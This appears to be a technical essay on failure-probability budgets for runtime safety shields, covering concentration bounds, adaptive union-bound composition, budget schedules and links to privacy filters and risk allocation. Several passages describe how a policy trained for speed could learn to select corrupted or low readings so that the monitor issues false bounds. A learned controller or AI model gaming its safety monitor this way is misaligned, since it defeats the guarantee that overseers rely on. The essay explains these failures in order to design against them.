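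Hoeffding's inequality needs limits on the noise. If the errors are independent, have mean zero and always lie between a and b, the chance that their weighted average exceeds t is at most

exp(−2t² / ((b − a)² · Σλᵢ²)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for t gives the margin

t = (b − a) · √(Σλᵢ²) · √(½ ln(1/ε)).

The paper's appendix seems to be missing the last square root. It gives the final factor as ln(1/√ε), which equals ½ ln(1/ε). For small ε, the printed formula is safe but makes the margin wider than necessary.

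The total budget in the experiment was 10⁻³ for 80,000 steps. A hand-written inference policy averaged twenty readings whenever it had that many within 100 m. Each inference used a fraction of the remaining budget equal to the number of steps since the last inference divided by 80,000. With the full budget remaining, an inference after twenty steps used 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows the margins for twenty equally weighted readings at that probability of failure. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 m/s², and the Gaussian row is included only for comparison.

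| Rule | What the designer must know | Margin for n readings | Margin for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian shape, σ | σ · z(ε)/√n | 0.19 m/s² |
| Hoeffding | Limits a and b | (b − a)√(ln(1/ε)/2n) | 0.37 m/s² |
| Chebyshev | σ only | σ/√(nε) | 77 m/s² |

Chebyshev's margin is useless here, since the designer already knows that f is at most 3 m/s². The monitor would have to average about 13,000 readings before the margin alone came down to 3 m/s². As expected, the train with Chebyshev bounds scored 5.4, no better than the worst-case shield's 5.5. The adaptive shield scored 7.0 with Hoeffding bounds. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the Hoeffding margin was 1.02 m/s², nearly three times as wide as necessary.

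With Hoeffding's inequality, too, allowing an inference a smaller probability of failure widens its margin only a little. Cutting the total budget from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ should widen the first margin only from 0.34 to 0.49 m/s². When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with budgets across that range, the average scores stayed between 6.8 and 7.0.

Knowing more about the noise would reduce the margin more than allotting the inference a larger failure probability would. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even when every error is either −0.3 or 0.3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. Uniform errors are less spread out, and a tail bound that uses this fact gives a margin of 0.21.

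### Bounds that cost nothing

The Hoeffding margin of 0.37 is larger than the sensor's largest possible error. If no error exceeds 0.3, then ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + 0.3 is certain to be an upper bound on f(x), and the monitor can use it without drawing on the safety budget. The Hoeffding margin drops below 0.3 only when n exceeds 2 ln(1/ε). At this ε, that requires at least 31 readings, but the experiment used batches of 20.

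The certain bound also improves with more readings, and does so faster. Because all twenty certain bounds hold, the lowest holds too, and the monitor can pick it after seeing the values. Among twenty uniform errors, one is usually close to 0.3, and the bound from that reading is almost exact. Without drift, the lowest of the twenty bounds is on average only 0.03 m/s² above the true value. If the readings are spread evenly over distances of up to 100 m, drift raises this to about 0.11, whereas the Hoeffding bound, with its own drift, is about 0.49 above. A monitor that used none of its failure budget would therefore have had better bounds than the one that scored 7.0, but Feng and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

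The free bound is vulnerable to a single faulty reading. If one reading is too low by 2 m/s², the lowest of the twenty bounds will almost certainly be false. The same fault shifts an average of the twenty readings by only 0.1 m/s², which the Hoeffding margin would probably cover.

The shield language has two constructs for bounds that use no budget. A direct assignment, such as f̄ := F, sets a bound that the designer can prove from her assumptions alone. The other, BEST, calculates a bound from each of several earlier moments and keeps the lowest. In the train's shield it reads

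f̄ := BEST i : f̄ᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|

and carries old bounds forward to the train's present position. If the old bound was true, the new one is too, so there is no new chance of error to charge for. To obtain the free bound for uniform noise, the monitor could run AGGREGATE on each reading alone with a charge of zero, which gives a margin of exactly 0.3, and let BEST carry the results forward.

Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so a reading with Gaussian noise never yields a bound of this kind without using some of the failure budget. Real sensors do have limits, if only because their output range is finite, but those limits may be too wide to be useful. A designer who can justify a narrow limit should check what bound it gives on its own before she allocates any of the budget to averages.

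### Evidence that is either right or wrong

Some inferences have no margin to adjust. Feng and colleagues give a case study based on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in which a plane meets an intruder. An intruder that complies with the system will not climb towards a plane above it or descend towards one below it, so the plane can avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre. The monitor has two sources of evidence, a radio call after five seconds and an analysis of the intruder's path after ten. Each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of classifying a non-compliant intruder as compliant and a 10% chance of failing to recognise a compliant one.

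The budget per encounter is 10⁻⁷. Concluding from one source that the intruder complies would carry a 10⁻⁴ probability of error, a thousand times the whole budget. If both sources agree and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget. The monitor must allocate at least 10⁻⁸ to draw this conclusion, and allocating more of the budget adds nothing. Because the monitor has to wait for both sources, it recognises only 0.9², or 81%, of compliant intruders and treats the rest as potentially hostile.

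The 10⁻⁸ probability of a false conclusion holds only if the two sources fail independently. If a single fault could corrupt both, for example by attaching the radio call and the flight path to the wrong aircraft, the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴, and no inference about compliance would fit the budget.

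## Why the charges add up, and when they do not

An inference policy chooses its charges while the train is running, after earlier inferences have influenced the train's position and speed. The textbook union bound covers a list of events whose probabilities the designer knows in advance. A safety budget relies on a slightly stronger result that lets the policy choose each charge as it goes. The proof takes a few lines, but it depends on two rules about data that a monitor can easily break.

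### The composition result

Number the inferences in a run 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Hₜ be everything that has happened before inference t, including the train's movements, the earlier bounds and the list of available readings, but not the values of readings that the monitor has yet to use. The result has three conditions:

- The policy chooses the charge εₜ, the readings and their weights from Hₜ alone.
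- Whatever Hₜ is, if all bounds so far are true, inference t produces a false bound with probability at most εₜ.
- In every possible run, the charges add up to at most the budget β.

Then, writing E for the average over all possible runs,

P(at least one false bound) ≤ E[ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …] ≤ β.

To prove this, let Fₜ be the event that inference t produces the first false bound of the run. If a run contains any false bounds, exactly one of them comes first, so the probability of at least one false bound is P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) + …. Fₜ can happen only if all earlier bounds are true, in which case inference t fails with probability at most εₜ. So P(Fₜ | Hₜ) ≤ εₜ, and averaging over histories gives P(Fₜ) ≤ E[εₜ]. (If the run ends before inference t, εₜ is zero.) Adding these inequalities gives the first half of the result. The second half follows because a quantity that never exceeds β cannot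 average more than β.

For example, suppose the budget is 10⁻⁶ and a policy always makes one inference at a charge of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The train later reaches a steep stretch on one trip in four, and the policy uses the remaining 6 × 10⁻⁷ there. The average total charge is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability of a false bound is at most that. Even if the designer doesn't know how often steep stretches occur, she knows that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶.

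*A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) builds the same addition into a system for proving programs correct. If one command fails with probability at most β₁ and the next with probability at most β₂, the two in sequence fail with probability at most β₁ + β₂. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses later inputs after seeing earlier outputs, which is a sensible way to model an untrusted controller. The paper also shows how to add a variable to the program that starts at zero and grows by the failure probability of each random draw. A safety budget keeps the same count, but subtracts each probability from the tolerated total.

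In that system the failure probability of a command is a fixed number. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a resource that a program can split, save and spend, in amounts that may depend on earlier results. The rules also permit averaging over random outcomes. If a program picks a list length from 0 to K uniformly at random, then runs a step with error probability ε on each item, it needs credits for only K/2 steps, although it may run K.

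By the same reasoning, a train that meets a steep stretch on half its trips could use a failure budget of 2 × 10⁻⁶ on each of those trips and zero on the others, and its overall probability of a false bound would still be at most 10⁻⁶. Feng and colleagues' shield enforces the limit in every run, so it would not allow this, but its guarantee does not depend on an estimate of how common steep stretches are.

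### What replaces independence

The proof requires each charge to be valid given the history, which is a stronger condition than being valid on average. The errors need not be independent, because the proof never multiplies their probabilities.

Statisticians draw the same distinction when they test a stream of hypotheses and want to limit the chance of even one false discovery. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) describes the basic method, which divides an error budget among the hypotheses in advance and works however the tests depend on each other. If the shares depend on earlier results, the paper's method also requires each test to be valid given those results.

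For example, suppose a faulty sensor garbles exactly one reading in every batch of twenty, making it far too low, and each reading is equally likely to be the garbled one. A policy that always uses the seventh reading fails 5% of the time, which matches its charge of 5%. But suppose the sensor's supply voltage also flickers whenever it garbles a reading, and the policy has access to the voltage. A policy trained to make the train fast may learn to choose the reading that coincides with the flicker, because garbled readings lead to low bounds and low bounds let the train accelerate. It would then fail every time, although its charge would still be 5%.

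### From a fixed history to a moving train

Feng and colleagues prove their main safety theorem (Theorem 4.4) using a lemma about a single control cycle (Lemma F.3). They call a state consistent if the model's assumptions and the invariant hold, the current and recorded bounds are true, and the remaining budget is not negative. According to the lemma, a consistent state leads to another consistent state with probability at least 1 minus the budget spent in that cycle. The amount spent depends only on the state and the policy's action, so it is fixed before the noise has any effect. Applying the composition result to the sequence of cycles gives the theorem.

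The paper's proof sketch leaves this last addition to the reader, whereas Aguirre and colleagues checked all their results with the proof assistant Coq. The paper also says little about the step from its definition of a sound inference to a real run. An inference is sound under this definition if, for any fixed sequence of states in which the bounds were true, and with new noise drawn for every reading, the resulting bound is false with probability at most ε. But on a real train the sequence of states is not fixed, because earlier readings helped to determine it. The guarantee for fixed histories applies to a real run only if the history contains no information about the noise in the readings the monitor is about to use.

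The algorithm achieves this with a formal device, drawing the noise in a reading only when the reading is used, even if it was taken many cycles earlier. The policy fixes the charge and a set of weights before the noise is drawn, so nothing in the history can depend on the noise. Given the history, the noise therefore has exactly the distribution that the definition assumes, and the composition result applies.

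A real monitor has to take its readings as they occur and store them where neither the policy nor the controller can access them. The two arrangements are equivalent as long as nothing else has used the stored values. This restriction is awkward because a train's controller might well need the same accelerometer readings. If the controller has them, their noise affects how it drives and therefore where the train goes, and the monitor can no longer safely let the policy choose among readings from the last twenty cycles. The designer could give the controller its own sensor, or have the monitor use each reading in the cycle it arrives, before passing it on.

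### The policy must not see unused values

The policy may depend on which readings exist, where the train took them and how much budget remains, but it must not depend on the values of unused readings.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, take twenty readings of the same slope with independent Gaussian errors and a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m/s². At a charge of 1%, the margin on one reading is 2.33σ, or 0.233 m/s². Any one of the twenty possible bounds is false with probability 1%. A policy that can see the values picks the lowest reading and pays 1% for one inference. But the lowest bound is false whenever any of the twenty is false, which happens with probability

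1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%.

With a hundred readings to choose from, the figure is 63%. At more realistic charges the percentages are tiny, but the ratio of error probability to charge is slightly worse. With a charge of 10⁻⁸ for the best of twenty readings, the error probability is 2 × 10⁻⁷, twenty times the charge.

Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical tests and reporting the one that worked. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards a policy for whatever makes the train faster. A neural network with access to the values would therefore be rewarded for learning it.

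Cheating by picking the lowest of the twenty bounds gains little in this example. That bound is on average 0.46σ above the true value. Averaging all twenty readings, at the same charge of 1%, gives a bound that is on average 0.52σ above the true value and false only 1% of the time.

The ban covers only readings the monitor has not yet used. In the experiments, the policy's inputs included the current bounds, which the monitor had calculated from earlier readings. This is harmless because the monitor will never use those readings again.

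If a sensor's software drops suspicious readings, the presence of a reading gives information about its error even before its value is seen. In the extreme case, the software drops every reading above the true value, so all the remaining errors are in the dangerous direction and the chance that a reading breaks its margin doubles from 1% to 2%. Feng and colleagues' model excludes this by making the availability of a reading depend only on the state of the system. A designer would have to check that her sensor behaves that way.

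### No second use in a later cycle

Hiding the values from the policy is not enough if the monitor may reuse a reading later. Once an inference has used a reading, the shield's decision and the train's next state depend on it. The train's measured speed can then give the policy information about the hidden value.

Suppose the train takes one reading per cycle for twenty cycles, again with independent Gaussian errors. In each cycle the monitor makes an inference from the new reading, with a charge of 10⁻⁶ and a margin of 4.75σ. With this slope, the guard permits acceleration only if the reading is too low by more than 2σ, which has a probability of 2.3%. The inferences are sound so far, and even a reading that is too low by 3σ gives a true bound.

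The policy now makes a second inference as soon as the train accelerates, using the reading that allowed the acceleration, at a charge of 1%. The margin shrinks to 2.33σ, so the bound drops by 2.4σ and the train can go faster still. The policy has no access to the values, but it makes this inference only after the train accelerates, so in effect it selects a reading that is too low by more than 2σ. The error exceeds 2.33σ in 44% of such readings. The train has a 37% chance of accelerating at least once in twenty cycles, so the second inference produces a false bound in about 16% of runs, even though the charges never add up to more than 1.002%.

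Reuse would be safe if the designer had fixed the whole plan in advance, because the ordinary union bound covers such a plan. An example is a second inference from the first reading in cycle five, at a charge of 1%, whatever the train is doing by then. But the inference module cannot check whether a neural network's choice depends on the train's speed, so it forbids all reuse in later cycles. Time-uniform bounds, which hold at all times at once with a single error probability, allow a monitor to keep using accumulated data, though they have wider margins.

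### Several bounds from the same readings

Within one cycle, the monitor may use a reading for as many inferences as the budget allows. The policy fixes which inferences to make before the monitor uses any values, so none of the choices can depend on the noise.

The shield for the train with unknown throttle constants θ and φ uses a lower bound on θ, an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. All three bounds can come from the same readings. If each has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the monitor deducts 3 × 10⁻⁸ from the safety budget, with no reduction for the shared data.

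The formula for the bound on φ contains the upper bound on θ that the monitor has just calculated, possibly from the same readings. The definition of soundness assumes that all existing bounds are fixed before new noise is drawn, so it does not strictly cover a bound that already depends on that noise. The proof can close this gap by treating the cycle's three inferences together. Given the history before the cycle, each inference's averaged noise exceeds its margin with probability at most 10⁻⁸. If none of the three exceeds its margin, all three bounds are true. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bound is false is therefore at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. The composition result then applies to the whole cycle as a single step with that charge.

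After an inference, the algorithm marks every measurement from the same time step as used, even if the inference needed only one of them. This makes no difference on the train, which takes only one measurement per step, but a vehicle with two sensors might lose a measurement it could still have used.

Feng and colleagues say only that this prevents reuse, but shared noise is a good reason for it. Their language allows two measurements in the same time step to contain the same noise term, as they might if two instruments sat on the same vibrating plate. Using one in an inference would then reveal something about the error in the other, and saving the second for later would amount to reusing the first. The formal device of drawing noise at the moment of use would also break down, since the algorithm would draw a new value for noise that had already affected the train. Marking the whole step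 as used avoids both problems without any analysis of which measurements share noise. (Noise that persists from one time step to the next is a different problem, and this rule does not solve it.)

### How much the sum overstates the risk

For two events A and B, the probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The union bound drops the last term, so it is exact when the events cannot happen together and poor when they usually do, as Aguirre and colleagues point out.

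For example, the lower and upper bounds on θ cannot both be false if the monitor calculates them from the same weighted average, because the lower bound is false only when the noise is far too low and the upper bound only when it is far too high. The sum of the two charges is then exactly the probability that one of the margins fails.

When errors are independent and rare, the probability of at least one error is very close to the sum of their individual probabilities. If those probabilities add up to a budget of 10⁻⁶, the sum is too high by about one part in two million.

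At the other extreme, if n errors always coincide, the probability that any of them occurs is only ε, but the monitor deducts nε. This would happen if it made ten identical inferences from the same average to supply ten parts of the shield. The monitor can avoid the excess by making the inference once and copying the result, which requires no further deduction.

Coincidence between cycles is hardly a concern. Because reuse is banned, each cycle's inferences rely on new noise, and with an exact Gaussian margin, the chance that the noise exceeds the margin is the same whatever happened before. If the charges are fixed, these events are therefore independent from one cycle to the next, and the sum is almost exact for them.

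Most of the slack is in the individual charges, because the drift term covers the worst case for the track. Consider the earlier reading from 20 m back, with σ = 0.05 m/s², a drift of 0.05 and a charge of 10⁻⁸. If the slope has not changed over those 20 m, the bound is false only if the error exceeds the sum of the margin and the drift, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The charge is then roughly 500 times larger than it needs to be. A designer who wants to waste less of the budget should therefore examine the margins before looking for a better way to add charges.

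### The same account in data privacy

Differential privacy has a very similar accounting problem. Analysts put questions to a confidential database, and the system adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any individual. In the usual definition, changing one person's record changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of eᴸ, plus a small probability δ. L is the privacy loss, and δ allows for rare cases in which the loss is much larger. (The literature writes ε for L, but here ε already stands for a charge.)

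Each answer reveals a little more, and an analyst may use the previous answers to decide what to ask next and how much privacy to give up for it. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) first studied this adaptive setting in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. They introduced the privacy filter, a rule that stops the analyst before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes the simplest form, which allows further questions as long as the sum of the losses stays within the budget. A safety budget applies the same rule to charges. Rogers and colleagues prove that plain sums remain valid when the analyst chooses the amounts adaptively, and they handle the δ terms by splitting on the first failure, as in the proof above.

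Privacy losses can also add up more slowly than a plain sum. If the system answers 10,000 questions with a loss of 0.001 each, the sum is 10, which would allow a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and leave hardly any privacy. A result called advanced composition reduces the total to about 0.53, a factor of 1.7, if δ is increased by 10⁻⁶. For small losses, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

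Advanced composition can bound the total privacy loss below the sum of the individual losses because losses can cancel. One noisy answer may suggest that a certain person is in the database and the next may suggest the opposite, much as errors partly cancel in an average of readings. Failures don't cancel, because a true bound in one cycle does not correct a false bound in another. In general, no rule can give a smaller bound than the sum of the failure probabilities, because the probability of at least one failure equals that sum when no two failures can happen together. Even in advanced composition, the δ terms, which are failure probabilities, add up.

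If a designer applied the square-root rule to failures, with 10,000 inferences and a budget of 10⁻⁶, she would allow 10⁻⁸ per inference instead of 10⁻¹⁰. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one false margin would then be about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the budget. Using the correct charge of 10⁻¹⁰ widens the margins only slightly.

The slower rules are also harder to combine with adaptive choices. Rogers and colleagues show that the advanced formula does not give a valid limit when the amounts inserted into it were chosen adaptively. Their own filter has the right growth rate but large constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter that matches the advanced formula, constants included. For finer measures, which describe privacy by a whole curve instead of one or two numbers, *f-Differential Privacy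 Filters* (2026) gives conditions under which the natural filter fails after only two adaptive steps. Adding failure probabilities remains valid under adaptive choices, which is a good reason to accept its small inefficiency.

Rogers and colleagues also define a privacy odometer, which reports the loss so far without a preset budget for it. It still has a preset limit on the sum of the δ terms, and the reported loss becomes infinite once the sum passes that limit. A safety budget likewise gives a guarantee in advance about all runs together, and the amount used in one run does not measure how dangerous that run was.

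For instance, suppose the true slope is just too steep for the guard to permit acceleration. The monitor makes a first inference at a charge of 10⁻⁷. If the train then accelerates, the monitor makes no further inferences and leaves the rest of the budget unused. Otherwise it uses the remaining 9 × 10⁻⁷ on more attempts. Across all trips, the probability of a false bound is at most 10⁻⁶. But the guard can permit acceleration after the first inference only if the bound is false, so the trips that end with nine tenths of the budget unused are exactly the ones on which the first inference gave a false bound.

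## Dividing the budget among cycles

The safety guarantee depends only on the sum of the charges, so the designer can divide the budget among cycles in any way. The division determines how wide the margins are in each cycle. With Gaussian noise, few divisions are much better than equal shares, but some are much worse. One common planning practice fails to keep the total within the budget.

### Fixed schedules

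The table compares five ways to divide a total budget of 10⁻⁶ among the 36,000 cycles of a monitor that runs ten times a second for an hour. The margins are in multiples of the sensor's standard deviation σ and assume a single reading with Gaussian noise, and t is the number of the inference.

| Schedule | First charge | Last charge | First margin | Last margin | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
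| Equal shares, every cycle | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.56σ | 6.56σ | none |
| Equal shares, every 100th cycle | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.83σ | 5.83σ | none |
| In proportion to 1/t², every cycle | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.85σ | 8.03σ | 0.002% |
| 1/36,000 of the remainder, every cycle | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.56σ | 6.70σ | 37% |
| 1% of the remainder, every cycle | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ | 5.61σ | 27.4σ | almost none |

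A single inference that used the whole budget would have a margin of 4.75σ. Sharing the budget equally among 36,000 inferences widens that margin by only 38%.

Inferring once every 100 cycles reduces the margin from 6.56σ to 5.83σ. Each inference can then average 100 readings, which reduces the margin much further, to 0.58σ, if the slope hardly changes over that distance. The slope does change on the hilly track, so suppose the designer allows for a change of 0.0025 m/s² per metre. If the train runs at 30 m/s, σ is 0.1 m/s², and the true slope happens to stay constant, an inference from 100 readings every ten seconds gives a bound that is on average 0.43 m/s² too high at first and 1.18 m/s² too high by the next inference. With ten readings once a second, the excess stays between 0.23 and 0.31 m/s². Inferring from every reading separately gives an excess of 0.66 m/s², or about 0.53 m/s² if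 the monitor keeps the lowest of its recent bounds. Once a second is the best of the three for this track, and the choice of interval matters far more than any adjustment to the shares.

A designer can use the 1/t² schedule without knowing when the run will end. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so charges of 6β/(π²t²) never total more than the budget β, however long the run. But the first inference uses 61% of the budget and the first ten use 94%. After about 15 seconds, every charge is smaller than an equal share. For a train whose only stop comes at the end of the hour, the narrowest margins therefore come at the start, when they are least useful.

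### A share of what remains

A rule that allots each inference a fraction of the remaining budget cannot exceed the total budget. Feng and colleagues used such a rule in their fixed-track experiment. The fraction was the number of steps since the last inference divided by the total of 80,000 steps.

The rule looks as though it would use up the budget exactly, because the fractions add up to one. It doesn't, because each fraction applies to a smaller remainder. With one inference every 20 steps, the monitor makes 4,000 inferences and each leaves 3,999/4,000 of what was there before. At the end,

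(1 − 1/4,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the budget remains. The interval hardly affects this: with only ten inferences, one every 8,000 steps, 35% would remain.

The remedy is to apply the same fraction to the original budget. Every inference after 20 steps is then charged 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the charges add up to the full budget of 10⁻³. Under the published rule, the last charge is 9.2 × 10⁻⁸, and more than a third of the budget is left unused. This had almost no effect on the train in that experiment, because the margin came from Hoeffding's inequality, and for twenty readings the smaller charge widens it only from 0.37 to 0.38 m/s².

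Spending a fixed fraction of the remaining budget on each inference also works well when a run overruns its schedule. In the one-hour example, the margin would be only 6.85σ after two hours, whereas a monitor with equal shares would have spent its whole budget in the first hour. But the fraction has to suit the number of inferences. At 1% per inference, the remaining budget halves every 69 inferences, or about every seven seconds, and the margin becomes too wide to be useful long before the hour is over.

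### Equal shares in other methods

Equal division is also common where the budget covers something other than inference. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that estimates and regulates the risk from a deployed AI system. They attribute this risk to the AI system's data, hardware and model, and set an acceptable level for each of these three components. They want the probability that any component exceeds its level during the next T steps to be at most δ. By the union bound, it is enough to limit the probability for each component at each step to δ/(3T). Banerjee and Raju recommend this equal split when there is no principled reason to favour one component or step, but note that it need not be efficient.

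The theorem also requires the estimated probabilities to be accurate. If an estimate can be too low by as much as c, the regulator has to keep it below δ/(3T) − c, so c must not exceed δ/(3T). This limit is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a tolerance of 1% over 60 steps, and 9.3 × 10⁻¹² for a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ over 36,000 steps. To confirm a probability as small as the second limit from experience alone, an engineer would need more than 10¹¹ independent observations without a violation. The train's monitor avoids this problem only because the designer assumes the shape of the noise and calculates the probabilities from it.

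In *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds*, Koh, Bang and Han (2026) plan a vehicle's motion with a simplified model that is valid only in a region around the planned path. They limit the total probability of leaving that region and divide it equally among the N steps. They say an optimised split would be less conservative but would add N unknowns to the optimisation and make it harder to solve.

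Equal division probably widens their margin more than it widens the train's. They bound the chance of leaving the region by applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance from the path, which amounts to using Chebyshev's inequality. The margin then grows in proportion to 1/√ε. Dividing a budget equally among 36,000 steps makes such a margin √36,000, or about 190, times as wide, compared with 1.38 times for a Gaussian margin. The division of the budget therefore matters more when the designer knows less about the noise.

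### Larger charges where margins matter

A wide margin matters more in some cycles than in others. On the open line it does not affect the train's motion, because the guard permits acceleration anyway, but near a station the same margin may force the train to brake early.

Suppose that narrowing the margin by one standard deviation in cycle t is worth wₜ to the designer, for instance in seconds saved. Increasing a charge ε by a small amount d narrows a Gaussian margin of z standard deviations by about d/(zε) standard deviations. In the best division, the same small increase in charge is worth the same in every cycle, because otherwise the designer could gain by moving budget from one cycle to another. So wₜ/(zₜεₜ) must be equal in all cycles. Since z varies little, the charges should be roughly proportional to the weights wₜ.

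For example, suppose 360 of the 36,000 cycles are near a station and matter 100 times as much as the others. The proportional rule allots a failure probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ to each of these cycles and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ to each of the others. Compared with an equal division, the margin falls from 6.56σ to 5.94σ near the station and rises to 6.66σ on the open line. If the monitor made no inferences on the open line, the margin near the station would be 5.83σ. Even with such unequal weights, the proportional rule reduces the margin near the station by only about a tenth.

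### Letting a planner divide the risk

The weights depend on where the vehicle goes, and the best route may depend on how the designer divides the risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) choose the route and the division together in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. In their main example, a small automated aircraft takes passengers from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, by way of a scenic area. It has to avoid a no-fly zone and a storm, and turbulence may push it off course. The passengers accept a 1% chance of missing a goal, such as reaching the scenic area in time, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a forbidden area.

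Earlier planners had used the union bound to split such a limit into equal limits for the individual constraints. Ono and colleagues call the resulting loss "non-negligible" and let the individual limits vary, an approach known as risk allocation. A simple way to find good limits is to start from equal ones and improve them repeatedly:

1. Find the best route under the current limits.
2. Calculate the actual risk at each point of the route. Where it is below the limit, the constraint is slack. Where the two are equal, the constraint is holding the vehicle back.
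3. Lower each slack limit part of the way towards the actual risk.
4. Divide the freed probability among the constraints that hold the vehicle back, and return to the first step.

The process stops when the route no longer improves. It never makes the route worse, because the old route still satisfies all the new limits.

Suppose a vehicle passes ten points with a total tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and a position error of 1 m (one standard deviation). Nine of the points are far from any obstacle, and the tenth is where it cuts close to a corner. With equal limits of 10⁻⁷, it has to stay 5.20 m from the corner. If each round halves the limits at the other nine points and gives the freed tolerance to the corner, the corner's limit rises to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ after one round and 7.75 × 10⁻⁷ after two. The required distance falls to 4.87 m, then 4.80 m, and approaches 4.75 m, which is 45 cm, or 9%, less than with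 equal limits. That difference could decide whether a narrow gap is passable.

Ono and colleagues' planner handles the general problem in three layers. With no obstacles and a fixed timetable, the problem is convex (any local optimum is also a global one), so standard software can solve it. When there are obstacles, the planner must also choose which side to pass them on, and when the timetable is flexible, it must choose when to reach each goal. It searches these choices, ruling out whole groups of options at once.

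In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) divide the risk while the vehicle is moving. In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new position. Barbosa and Löfberg object that fixed shares allow the same risk whether an obstacle is near or far, so they have the controller set the shares each time it plans.

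Barbosa and Löfberg also let the controller choose how strongly the vehicle will correct for disturbances. A stronger correction keeps the vehicle closer to its path, which reduces the margin for a given risk. The margin is the spread of the vehicle around its path multiplied by the Gaussian factor z(γ), where γ is the share of risk. Optimising both factors freely is intractable, so they calculate a set of correction rules in advance and have the controller pick one per plan. They also replace z(γ) with approximations that fast solvers can handle. They test this on a vehicle that must reach a target area in a two-dimensional plane, with and without an obstacle.

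There are three versions of the approximation, based on 1/z, √z and log z, and all err on the side of wider margins. How much wider depends on the size of the risk. The table shows the margins that follow from the published coefficients. (For the 1/z version, the paper's table seems to have swapped two of the coefficients, and the figures here assume the order that fits the curve.)

| Risk | Exact margin | 1/z version | √z version | log z version |
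|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33σ | 2.33σ | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 6.32σ | 4.75σ | 5.04σ |
| 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.56σ | 18.3σ | 6.95σ | 9.98σ |

At a risk of 1%, all three versions are almost exact. At the smaller risks that a safety budget allots to each cycle, only the √z version stays close. With the 1/z version, the controller would lose far more to the approximation than it could gain from dividing the budget better.

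### When each new plan gets the full tolerance

In a scheme like Barbosa and Löfberg's, the risk limit applies to a single plan, but the controller replans at every step. If each plan starts with the full tolerance, every plan can satisfy the limit while the run as a whole exceeds it.

Suppose a planner allows a risk of 10⁻⁶ for the rest of the hour and plans again in every cycle, each time with a new allowance of 10⁻⁶. The vehicle carries out only the first step of each plan, so the total risk is the sum of the risks of 36,000 first steps. If each plan divides its allowance equally among the remaining cycles, the first steps use 1/36,000 of it, then 1/35,999, and so on until the last cycle uses all of it. These fractions add up to about 11, so the total risk can reach 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If each plan covers only the next minute, every first step uses 1/600 of the allowance and the total is 60 times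 the allowance. In the worst case, each plan spends its whole allowance on the first step, and the total is 3.6%. A planner that chooses its own shares could come close to this if the tightest spot were always just ahead.

Control engineers call a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run a mission-wide constraint. To meet it, the controller must subtract each completed step's share from the budget and give the next plan only the remainder. The guarantee that Banerjee and Raju prove for the next T steps needs the same deduction if a regulator renews it at every step.

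### What the monitor can get back

Once a risky step has gone well, it is tempting to return its charge to the budget. Very little of it can go back. Let ε be the total tolerance, p the risk of the first step and r the risk of everything after it, given that the first step succeeded. The total risk is p + (1 − p)r, and this is at most ε if

r ≤ (ε − p)/(1 − p).

Plain subtraction would leave an allowance of ε − p after the first step. Given that the first step succeeded, the exact allowance is r = (ε − p)/(1 − p), which is larger by p(ε − p)/(1 − p). This increase is useful with a tolerance of 50% and a first step of 25%, where it raises the remaining allowance from 25% to 33%. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the increase is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, or one four-millionth of the budget. If the monitor added all of p back after every success, it would allow the full tolerance again in each cycle.

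The monitor can reuse probability that it set aside but never used, because an inference that never happens cannot fail. Suppose the budget is 10⁻⁶ and the line forks ahead, with inferences worth 8 × 10⁻⁷ needed on the left branch and 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the right. The train will take only one branch, so the monitor has to reserve only the larger amount, 8 × 10⁻⁷, rather than the sum of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which would exceed the budget. It can use the other 2 × 10⁻⁷ before the fork. If the train then goes right, 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the reserve becomes available for the rest of the trip. A designer who applies the ordinary union bound to a list of all possible inferences would wrongly conclude that the trip does not fit the budget.

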